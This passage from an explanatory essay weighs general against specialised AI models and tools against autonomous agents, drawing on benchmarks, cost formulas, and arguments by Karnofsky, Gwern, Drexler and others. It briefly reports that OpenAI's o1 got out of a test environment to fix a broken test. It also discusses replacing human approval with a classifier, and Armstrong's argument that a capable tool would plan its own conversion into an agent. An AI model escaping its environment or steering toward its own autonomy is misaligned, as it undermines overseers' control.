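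OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF tested both models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. The success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

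Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each language model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

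That test included only language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares them with dedicated robot models by combining results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated model. Dedicated models are still improving, but at the slower pace of the past two years. Playground sells evaluations to robot developers, so it benefits from interest in such rankings.

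An overall ranking can hide large differences between skills. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest between four general models, held in October 2026, before the latest releases. The four models were far ahead of specialised policies in instruction-following and spatial understanding. But on physical skills such as opening doors and pouring, all four trailed Paimon, a specialised policy.

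General models are also slow and expensive in this role. In one test with real robots, Playground found that the best language model finished about one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model fees. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, but the language models they tested made one every few seconds. A language model can get round this by writing a control program or sending commands to a trained policy, so fast specialised controllers remain useful even when a general model directs the robot.

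The newest general models may also have had some specialised training. Language models control robots by writing code, so those that are better at coding usually control robots better. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of winning. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this. If so, data for the task still mattered, but it was a developer of general models that used it.

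*Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) quotes people in the Chinese robot industry who say that valuations had rested on the assumption that general models could not take over this work. The same people now expect investors to be more selective.

### The argument for small models

Most of these contests reward the best answer to a hard problem. Much of the work inside an AI agent is easier. An agent booking a trip, for example, may call a language model dozens of times to read a date from an email, fill in a form or choose which program to run next. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that most such calls are narrow and repetitive, so a small model fine-tuned for them is good enough. They call a model small if it runs at a practical speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

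By one estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller one takes only a few GPU-hours. A small model can also be more reliable at some jobs. When an agent sends a request to another program, the format has to be exactly right, and a model trained on a single format is less likely to use the wrong one.

The table gives some of the strongest measured results for small models.

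| Small model | Parameters | Task | Larger models it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services' fine-tuned OPT | 350 million | Using software tools: 77.55% passed | ChatGPT with step-by-step reasoning: 26.00% |
| Salesforce's xLAM-2 | 8 billion | Using software tools | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 |
| Nvidia's fine-tuned Llama 3 | 8 billion | Judging how serious a problem in computer code is | Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, Nemotron-4 with 340 billion |
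| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | Reasoning | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

All the larger models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show that small models can match current general ones. But a better general model may add little on a narrow task, such as judging code problems, if a small model already does it as well as a company requires.

Belcak and colleagues also examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could reliably handle 40%, 60% and 70% of their calls. They based these estimates on how each agent works and did not test them by replacing any calls. If every call cost the same, the estimates would imply savings of 36–68% on running costs. The real savings would probably be smaller, because the calls that still need a large model tend to be longer and more difficult.

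Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument. It develops two of the small-model families that the paper praises and sells consumer graphics cards that can run them. But it also has an interest in the largest models, because it sells the processors that run them.

### What a task costs

Belcak and colleagues accept that large models might remain cheaper in practice. A provider that serves many customers with one model can keep its processors busy, while a company that runs its own specialised model may leave it idle for much of the day and also has to pay people to maintain it. They say "the jury is still out" and that the outcome depends heavily on the case.

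Prices per token exaggerate the differences between models, since some models use many more tokens than others. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. That was two and a half times the price of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But users can set Astra to spend less effort on each task. At low effort, it costs $0.46 per benchmark task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GLM-5.2*, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese general model, costs $0.44 at maximum effort. When both run at maximum effort, Astra scores 61 on the firm's index of overall ability and GLM-5.2 scores 53.

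Neither of these is a fine-tuned specialist, but their prices allow a rough calculation. Suppose a small model could do a company's task for 3 cents instead of 46, about the ratio that Belcak and colleagues describe. If collecting examples, fine-tuning and testing cost $20,000, the company would recover its money after about 47,000 tasks, which is the threshold V* calculated from dollar costs. Narrow tasks are usually simpler than benchmark ones and cost less with any model, so the true threshold could be several times higher. A small company might never run that many tasks, though a large one might in a week.

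### Sending each request to the right model

A company can also use both kinds of model through routing, which sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default for most agents, with large models as a fallback for hard cases such as multi-step reasoning or decisions that affect safety.

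In one common arrangement, the small model tries every request, and a check passes its failures on to the large model. Let c_s be the cost of a small-model answer, c_g the cost of a large-model answer and p the share of requests passed on. The average cost is c_s + p × c_g, which is lower than using the large model every time whenever

p < 1 − c_s / c_g

If the small model costs a tenth as much, routing saves money as long as it passes fewer than 90% of requests on to the larger model. If it passes on 30%, it saves 60%. This calculation leaves out the cost of checking and the harm from wrong answers that the check misses. Where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, that harm can easily outweigh the savings.

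Some companies buy routing as a service. *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Edwards, 2025) describes Not Diamond, a start-up whose software sends each task to whichever model should do it best. The company says 85% of businesses that use AI already use more than one model. IBM, which invested in Not Diamond, also recommends choosing a different model for each type of work. Most of the executives Edwards interviewed sell specialised products or invest in them, so their forecasts are weak evidence. More usefully, Babak Hodjat of the consulting firm Cognizant says his company uses large language models but "we don't need the biggest ones", because a model only has to be good enough to follow instructions and use tools in a limited field.

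Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a robot system that combines general and specialised models. GPT-6 Astra chooses the next goal, a specialised policy moves the robot, and a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters checks whether the robot has reached the goal. On tasks that require memory, such as finding an object after something has covered it, the system succeeded in 79% of attempts, about 35 percentage points more than the best published system that had no access to hidden information. It called Astra fewer than four times per attempt because the two cheaper models did the continuous work.

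### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation, which produced fast interatomic potentials from universal ones, also works for language models. DeepSeek made the 7-billion-parameter model in the table by training a smaller network on answers from its large reasoning model, R1. Nvidia trained its code reviewer on answers from GPT-4.

Belcak and colleagues outline how the owner of an agent could do this with its own records:

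1. Record the requests that the agent sends to the large model, and the answers.
2. Remove private information, and group similar requests to find tasks that recur.
3. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the recorded answers. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough.
4. Send those requests to the small model from then on, and retrain it as the work changes.

The large model thus does a job until there is enough data to train a cheaper replacement. Something similar may happen with robots. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that general agents could complete some manipulation tasks in simulation without human demonstrations, and suggests using their successful attempts to train specialised policies.

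Small models trained by distillation still depend on large ones. If developers stopped improving general models, distilled models would soon have nothing better to learn from.

### Which specialised models have lost ground

Baxter divides a learner into a part shared across tasks and a small part for each task, which helps explain why training from scratch has become less common. In a language model, the shared part includes grammar, general knowledge and basic reasoning. A company can now download this part free in an open-weight model and pay only to adapt the model.

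American companies are now doing this with Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a November report by the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies, such as Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They consider the trend a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work.

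These examples don't show how much of the companies' work runs on customised models, and some companies may use the models unchanged because of the price. But the chairs' proposed remedy suggests that customisation matters. They recommend building up American open models, which companies could adapt in the same way, and warn that replacing the Chinese ones later would take years.

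## Does an advantage for general models imply an advantage for agents?

Aurora can forecast smog, ocean waves and cyclones, but it cannot close a road or reroute a ship. General emulators only make predictions, and they save the same amount whether a person or a program acts on those predictions. The evidence on surrogates therefore supports generality but does not directly support autonomy, so anyone who expects agents to displace tools needs further arguments.

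### What autonomy has to pay for

Suppose a company can give a task to a person who uses a model as a tool, or to an agent built on the same model. Let c be the price of one answer from the model, n the number of answers the task takes, h the cost of the person's time, p the chance of a harmful mistake and D the damage it would do. With t for the tool and a for the agent, the costs are:

Tool: n_t × c + h + p_t × D

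Agent: n_a × c + p_a × D

The agent costs less when

h > (n_a − n_t) × c + (p_a − p_t) × D

An agent is cheaper than a person only if the person's time costs more than the agent's extra answers and extra mistakes. Suppose that time costs $15, the agent needs 40 more answers than the person does, and a mistake would cost $10,000. At 50 cents per answer, the extra answers cost $20, so the agent is more expensive even if it makes no additional mistakes. At 5 cents they cost $2, and the agent is cheaper as long as it raises the chance of a mistake by less than 0.13 percentage points. Even if answers were free, that limit would rise only to 0.15 points. Cheaper answers can remove an obstacle to using agents, but once answers are cheap, the choice depends mainly on the cost of people's time and the damage from mistakes.

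One mathematical result does connect agents with general models, but it runs from the agent to the model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. More exactly, its behaviour must contain an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. They describe an agent's competence with two numbers. It can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Their procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The choice reveals which goal is easier to achieve, and enough such choices give an estimate of P whose error is at most

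√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 steps and 0.05 for one that can handle 201. No procedure can recover anything useful about P from an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

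A company that wants a capable general agent therefore needs a system that contains a general model. But a system can contain such a model without being an agent. Aurora, for example, has a good model of the atmosphere and pursues no goals.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints it. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no goal of its own that would give it a reason to trick them.

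Karnofsky described tools and agents as two programs with the same first step:

- A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, and then explains the result to the user.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

In most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action, so they can replace the agent's second step with the tool's. Karnofsky expected this to be true of very general AI too, though without high confidence. He thought a general tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

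Karnofsky also answered two objections. One was that a tool may need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. People could approve a few safe ways of collecting data, and stop reviewing particular steps once they had proved reliable. The other objection was that some developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

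He based his expectation that tools would be the default on what software could do at the time. The best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the essayist Gwern Branwen, begins with a separate question, whether buyers would be content with tools.

### When human approval becomes the bottleneck

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If people's review takes a share r of the total time, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

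1 / [r + (1 − r)/s]

However large s becomes, this can never exceed 1/r.

| Share of time spent on review | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In Gwern's example of a share-trading program, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make the firm more than twice as fast. This puts the firm at a severe disadvantage against competitors whose programs trade without a person involved.

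The same law indirectly links faster answers to autonomy, because better tools can increase the gain from removing the person who uses them. Suppose an engineer waits 50 minutes for a simulation and spends 10 minutes judging the result. Skipping the judgement would save a sixth of the hour. With a surrogate 1,000 times as fast as the simulator, the wait falls to 3 seconds and judgement takes up more than 99% of the time. Skipping it would now make the process about 200 times as fast.

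The value of that reward depends on the rest of the work. If the wing then needs a month of wind-tunnel tests, saving ten minutes hardly matters. Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps have to follow one another. A company can hire more reviewers, let them check one task while the model works on the next, or have them check only a sample. These changes would help a firm that designs wings, but not a trader who has to react within microseconds.

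Gwern adds that people can worsen the results as well as delay them. In "advanced chess", where each player is a person with a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Mistakes like these would make p_a smaller than p_t in the cost formula, and the agent would be the better choice even if the person worked for free. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so everyone could see when people had stopped helping, and few businesses get such clear feedback.

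Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides some evidence on the value of human approval. It used to ask users before taking many kinds of action, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When it instead presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans. The high approval rate could mean that most actions were harmless or that people had stopped reading the requests. Either way, people seem to intervene far more often when they review plans than when they review single steps.

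In the new automatic mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. Among business customers who adopted the agent, people using this mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) than other users. If the mode were the only difference between the two groups, Amdahl's law would imply that approvals had taken up a fifth of the working time. But more productive programmers may also be more likely to choose the automatic mode, and Anthropic sells the product. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the mode hands routine checks to another program without removing people altogether.

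### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agency improves the answers themselves, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computation can put its effort where it will learn most.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the angle at which air stops following a wing's surface. The angle is between 0 and 20 degrees, and the engineer needs it to within 0.02 degrees. Simulating the whole range at that spacing takes about 1,000 runs. A program that starts in the middle and halves the remaining range after each run needs ten. In problems like this, the number of runs needed to reduce the error to ε is proportional to log(1/ε) with halving, compared with 1/ε when simulating the whole range.

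Most problems are noisier and have more than one unknown, so adaptive methods usually save less. Gwern cites gains of 50% or more from experiments that take extra measurements where the results vary most, and from medical trials that can stop early once the answer is clear. Sequential inference can save more when there are only a few observations.

Sometimes a system can learn very little from data it had no part in choosing. A record of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a model trained on it would learn little about gripping. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and adjusts can make progress. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

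These examples strongly support adaptive learning, but they give weaker support for agents. Gwern counts almost any choice a system makes as an action, including which part of an image to process and how long to compute. The program that halves the range of angles makes such choices, but the engineer still decides what to do with the result. The program therefore fits Karnofsky's description of a tool with a few approved ways of collecting data. Even when a system has to learn by acting, its developer can let it act during training and then sell a version that only gives advice, such as a Go program that suggests moves to a player.

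Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates a program from its surroundings. Drivers follow the routes that Google Maps suggests, so its suggestions change the traffic and sometimes make it worse. This is a good reason not to assume that tools are harmless, but it doesn't show that a program that drove the cars would find better routes.

Autonomy therefore improves answers most clearly when the useful data can come only from acting in the real world, not from simulation or supervised trials. A robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects in people's homes may need such data, whereas a wing designer with a good simulator can get useful data from simulation.

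### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. Where acting doesn't help, it can match the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A the set open to an agent and V the value of the outcome, then A contains everything in T, so

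max V over A ≥ max V over T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best strategy in each set, while buyers get whatever strategy training produces. In the forecasting tests by Jerome and Simon, for example, a model fine-tuned with LoRA could always have matched the original by keeping its added weights at zero, yet fine-tuning often made the forecasts worse.

According to Gwern, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to exceed the losses.

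Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that exploration can destroy or incapacitate an agent. They studied agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance eventually, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying every possible course of action to be sure it misses nothing. They proved that any given event will then either happen or become permanently out of reach. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too limited to destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

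An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this definition of optimality, because the definition only compares it with the best anyone could do from inside the trap. A tool that never explored might have achieved far more.

Commercial agents don't aim to master every conceivable environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will destroy themselves. But it does undermine the assumption that a long enough future always makes exploration worthwhile, because some mistakes are permanent. The theorem by Richens and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person, and asks for help less and less often. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, but for some time it depends on the supervision that autonomy is supposed to make unnecessary.

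The proof also leaves out the cost of checking an agent's work, correcting its errors and accepting legal responsibility for them. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

Tools also have drawbacks that are easy to miss. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that a system which acts only when prompted almost never intervenes wrongly, but that its users seldom measure how often it should have intervened and didn't. For example, if a monitoring tool doesn't report a failing pump until an engineer asks about it, the delay isn't recorded as an error. A comparison that counts only harmful actions will therefore unfairly favour tools.

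The superset argument better explains what developers sell. A company that has built an agent can also offer it as a tool by requiring approval for every action, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. The same product then serves buyers who want an agent and buyers who want a tool. This gives developers a reason to build agents, but each buyer must still decide how much to let the agent do.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggests another route from tools to agents in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal. The AI itself is one of the most powerful resources that person has, so for many goals the best plan will involve turning it into an agent. Critics replied that Google Maps doesn't propose becoming an agent when someone asks for directions. The argument doesn't apply to narrow tools such as a wing model, which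 can only return pressures. It is stronger for a general system that can propose any plan, but someone still has to accept the plan.

### Barak's forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that a language model trained to predict text can add intelligence to whatever person or program uses it, much as a forklift adds strength. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims of its own. Barak accepts that agents will be useful and that people need not approve everything they do, but he thinks the agents' intelligence can come from a model that, like the forklift, has no aims.

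Barak expects tools and agents to specialise more than they compete, with agents relying on large static predictors for most of the intellectual work. He expects this mainly because of the amount of training involved. A developer can make trillions of small adjustments to a model by having it predict existing text, but far fewer if the model has to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak estimated that text prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation used to build a system like GPT-3.5, with a small amount of further training afterwards.

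In the formula for K*, the fixed cost F_g would be the cost of building the predictor, and a tool and an agent would be two cheap adaptations of it. Success in building general models therefore lowers the cost of both. A developer with a good predictor can build an agent at little extra cost, so even modest demand for autonomy may be enough to make agents common.

The 99.9% figure is probably too high for current systems, since OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1, and o3 did far better at programming contests. Share of computation is also a poor measure of importance, because a small amount of further training may determine whether a system can finish a long task or only describe how to do it.

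A text predictor is less passive than an ordinary tool. Gwern notes that GPT-3 could imitate agents well after learning only to predict text. People wrote much of that text while pursuing their own goals, so a model that predicts it accurately has to learn something about how people pursue goals.

### How much initiative buyers want

People who want an agent may not want the most autonomous agent possible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a range of systems that begins with an ordinary thermostat. A better one might also open and close the windows. The most extreme system upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

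An agent saves buyers from working out each step themselves, which gives them a reason to move some way along this range. But the further they go, the more it matters whether they have stated their goal correctly. An agent told to reduce a wing's drag might produce a shape that nobody can manufacture, and one with wider powers might change the client's specification. Grace therefore expects economic pressure to favour limited agents that do most of what their users want without too many side effects. As minor evidence, Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Eric Drexler goes further and expects narrow services to do most of the work.

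This preference could weaken as agents improve. An employer may give a new employee a narrow role because they are likely to do other things badly, and may widen it later. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

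Current use fits both views. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps and let the agent work for longer, in some cases for more than 40 minutes, but also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that manual checking was the most common way to evaluate agents, and that it was more common for agents already in use than for a wider group that included prototypes. Only 38.7% of the teams with agents in use had explicitly compared them with an alternative, so many teams may not know whether a tool would have served them better.

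Side effects can also harm people other than the buyer, so the buyer has too little reason to avoid them. Grace therefore expects the market to produce more autonomy than is best for society, though still less than the maximum.

### Searching for an answer or applying a learned one

The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws a distinction that cuts across the one between tools and agents. In direct optimization, a system searches for the best answer to each new problem when it arises. In amortized optimization, it learns from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to an answer, as surrogates do. If x is the situation, y a possible response and U(x, y) its score, then:

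Direct: search for the y that makes U(x, y) as large as possible

Amortized: return f(x), where training has already fixed f

A chess program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and enough computing time, and it plays better with more time per move. A network that chooses a move without searching must first learn from millions of games, and its play depends on how well that training carries over to new positions.

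Both direct and amortized optimization can be used in a tool or an agent. Hybrid genetic search is a direct optimizer, but it can just print delivery routes for a manager. A trained robot policy is amortized, but it moves a real arm. Whether a system is autonomous therefore doesn't depend on whether it plans ahead.

Most capable agents combine planning with a network that suggests actions, because each method makes up for a weakness in the other. With 20 possible actions at every step, there are 64 million possible six-step plans. If a network picks the three most promising actions at each step, only 729 remain. In AlphaGo, networks suggested good moves and judged positions while a search looked ahead. Plans also go wrong because small prediction errors accumulate, as they do in long rollouts of physics models, so practical systems usually plan again after each step.

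Language models produce each token with a fixed amount of amortized computation, learned in training. When they reason at length, write several solutions and test them, as o1-ioi did in its programming contest, they add a form of search. Further training can amortize some of this search too. For example, a developer can sample many answers to every question and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest, or use the same scores to train the language model to give a good answer the first time. The choice depends on how many questions the model will have to answer, as does the choice between a simulator and a surrogate.

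### Does the combination make agents safer?

Millidge argues that mainly amortized agents should be safer than pure searchers. A searcher with enough computing time may find a strategy unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on whether it has the right goal. An amortized agent tends to stay close to its training data, so developers can influence its behaviour by choosing that data carefully. More computation should mostly make it better at reproducing what is in the data. Millidge is very uncertain, but expects advanced AI to combine the two methods and rely mainly on amortization, as people seem to do in familiar situations.

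Critics doubt that the amortized part offers much protection. Developers can add search to a language model whenever it is useful, and already do. A network might also learn to search internally if that helped it predict its training data. Even a network that does no search is hard to predict in unfamiliar situations, because nobody can test it on every kind. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of a test environment to fix a broken test. But such persistence could come either from searching for ways to reach a goal or from repeating habits that worked in training.

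A search that relies on a model's predictions can settle on an option because the model is wrong about it. In automatic wing design, for example, the search can pick shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates. These shapes are often unlike the training data, so the search can fail even when the model's average error is low. An engineer can catch the mistake by running the simulator on the chosen shape before anyone builds it. An agent that negotiates a contract or reorganises a company's files has no simulator of comparable accuracy, so it may discover the error only after acting.

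## Will general agents replace narrow tools or build and use them?

A general agent might keep using narrow tools instead of replacing them, partly because the tools can catch some of its mistakes. For example, an agent that designs a wing can test the shape in a simulator before anyone builds it. In 2019, researchers argued over whether advanced AI would consist of many narrow systems or one general one. Agents have since begun to build and run scientific models themselves, which provides some evidence on the question.

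### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI would consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translation, rather than a single agent that can do everything. Drexler called this collection Comprehensive AI Services.

The most important service in the collection is developing new services. If AI systems can do that, a set of fairly narrow systems can eventually cover any task, because anyone who needs a new ability can request a service that provides it. Drexler therefore treated the "comprehensive" in the name as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Some of the services might be agents, but progress would not depend on them.

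Part of the argument is amortization. Self-driving cars send their experience to a central development process, which improves the software for all of them. With N cars, experience accumulates N times as fast, and each car carries only 1/N of many development costs. An individual car can drive well without learning anything itself, like a surrogate, which stops learning once its training ends.

Drexler did not think this arrangement would be safe by default. People could use the services to build dangerous agents, and a group of connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

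### One large service or many small ones?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the theory with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, made four main objections:

- People use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need similar abilities, merging them is probably cheaper than building those abilities into each one.
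- Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing about Drexler's theory, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of it in mind and update it constantly, and could not see how one service would pass that impression to another.
- Systems trained end to end, from raw input to final result, were already beating systems whose parts people had designed.
- Something has to combine the services for each new task. This overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, so it might be much like the general agent that the services were supposed to make unnecessary.

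Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also argued from the success of end-to-end training. Shah expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computation, but thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

The economist Robin Hanson answered both critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?* He used "lump" to mean a set of tasks that separate systems would do much less efficiently. Hanson compared the critics' expectation of one enormous lump with Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would take over the economy. Firms stay smaller than that because they can buy things instead of making them. They tend to make what needs close coordination with their main decisions, or what is hard to specify in a contract, and buy the rest. Hanson thought the critics were making a similar mistake about software, since large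 systems have always needed a lot of internal structure.

One language model can translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, as Ngo's first objection would suggest. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models considerably weaken the argument that packing many abilities into one system adds needless complexity. The comparison with firms is also imperfect, because a growing firm has to train and supervise new staff, while a developer can copy a model along with everything it has learned.

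Hanson's reasoning works better for scientific tools. A wing surrogate predicts pressures from a wing's shape and flight conditions, so a user can specify exactly what it should do and test whether it does. An agent loses little by handing such a calculation to a separate model.

Handing work over still costs money, even between AI systems. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 records of coding agents at work and derived a break-even condition for delegating to another model. Delegation raised the total cost in half of the settings tested. The number of turns, meaning rounds of acting and reading the result, explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so a handover that adds several turns can cancel the saving from a cheaper model.

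### A trillion dollars per task

Drexler wrote just before developers began to pretrain one large language model and adapt it to many uses. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett revised the theory to account for this. In his hypothetical example, automating tasks separately costs $1 trillion per task, while a general system costs $999 billion to build once and then $1 billion to adapt to each task.

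In the formula for K*, the number of tasks at which the two options cost the same, F_s is $1,000 billion, F_g is $999 billion and a is $1 billion. Leaving out running costs:

K* = 999 / (1,000 − 1) = 1

| Tasks automated | Each task separately | One general system, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

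The options cost the same for the first task, and the general system is cheaper from the second. Barnett concluded that automation could arrive in one large step instead of spreading gradually from task to task, since almost nothing can be automated until someone spends the first $999 billion. But generality comes in degrees, so Barnett left open how sudden the step would be. The high fixed cost also implies that only a few firms will develop the leading general models.

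The example assumes much of its conclusion, because its general system costs slightly less than a specialist even for a single task. That might be true of a task such as running a company, which could need nearly every ability a general system has, but it isn't true of the surrogates researchers have measured. For Aurora and the air-quality specialist AIFS-COMPO, for example, K* is above seven.

Barnett still expected specialised models to survive, because a general model costs more to run. Once a company has fine-tuned a general model, it will want to compress it as far as the task allows. An AI translator probably needs far less computation than an AI chief executive.

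V*, the number of queries per task above which a specialist is cheaper, depends on how the specialist is built. Suppose the general model costs one cent more per answer than a specialist. A specialist built from scratch at Barnett's price would need about 100 trillion queries to become cheaper. If compressing the general model cost $10 million more than simply adapting it, the compressed version would need only a billion. The specialists that remain in use would therefore mostly be derived from general models, like the fast interatomic potentials that chemists distil from universal ones.

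Readers of Barnett's revision disagreed about whether the outcome would be one system or many. One critic argued that copies of ChatGPT share the same memories and largely the same values, and have no separate modules or rival factions, so they are much closer to a single agent than anything Drexler described. Barnett replied that each copy did a bounded job and that the copies did not coordinate to pursue long-term goals. People are general too, but they divide up their work. Another reader remembered Drexler remarking that all the services could exist inside one company, so dominance by a few developers would not by itself refute the theory.

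The critic accepted that millions of fine-tuned models owned by different companies would resemble Drexler's forecast, but did not expect this to happen. American firms have taken a step in that direction by customising Chinese open-weight models. For narrow tools, though, which model answers each query matters more than who owns the models or whether the copies would act together.

### When an agent builds the narrow model

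Drexler's critics mostly treated general agents and narrow systems as rivals. They gave less attention to how a general agent might make narrow systems easier to build. In the cost model, this lowers F_s and therefore V*. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which adaptation takes 10 GPU-hours and each answer takes 0.01 GPU-hours with the general model and 0.001 with a specialist.

| GPU-hours to build a specialist | Queries above which it pays |
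|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 50 | About 4,400 |
| 30 | About 2,200 |
| 20 | About 1,100 |
| 10 or less | Any number |

As agents get better at building specialists, it becomes worthwhile to build them for tasks with fewer queries. The effect could be smaller if general models also needed less compute to run. For example, if F_s fell to 30 and each answer from the general model took 0.004 GPU-hours, V* would be about 6,700 instead of 2,200.

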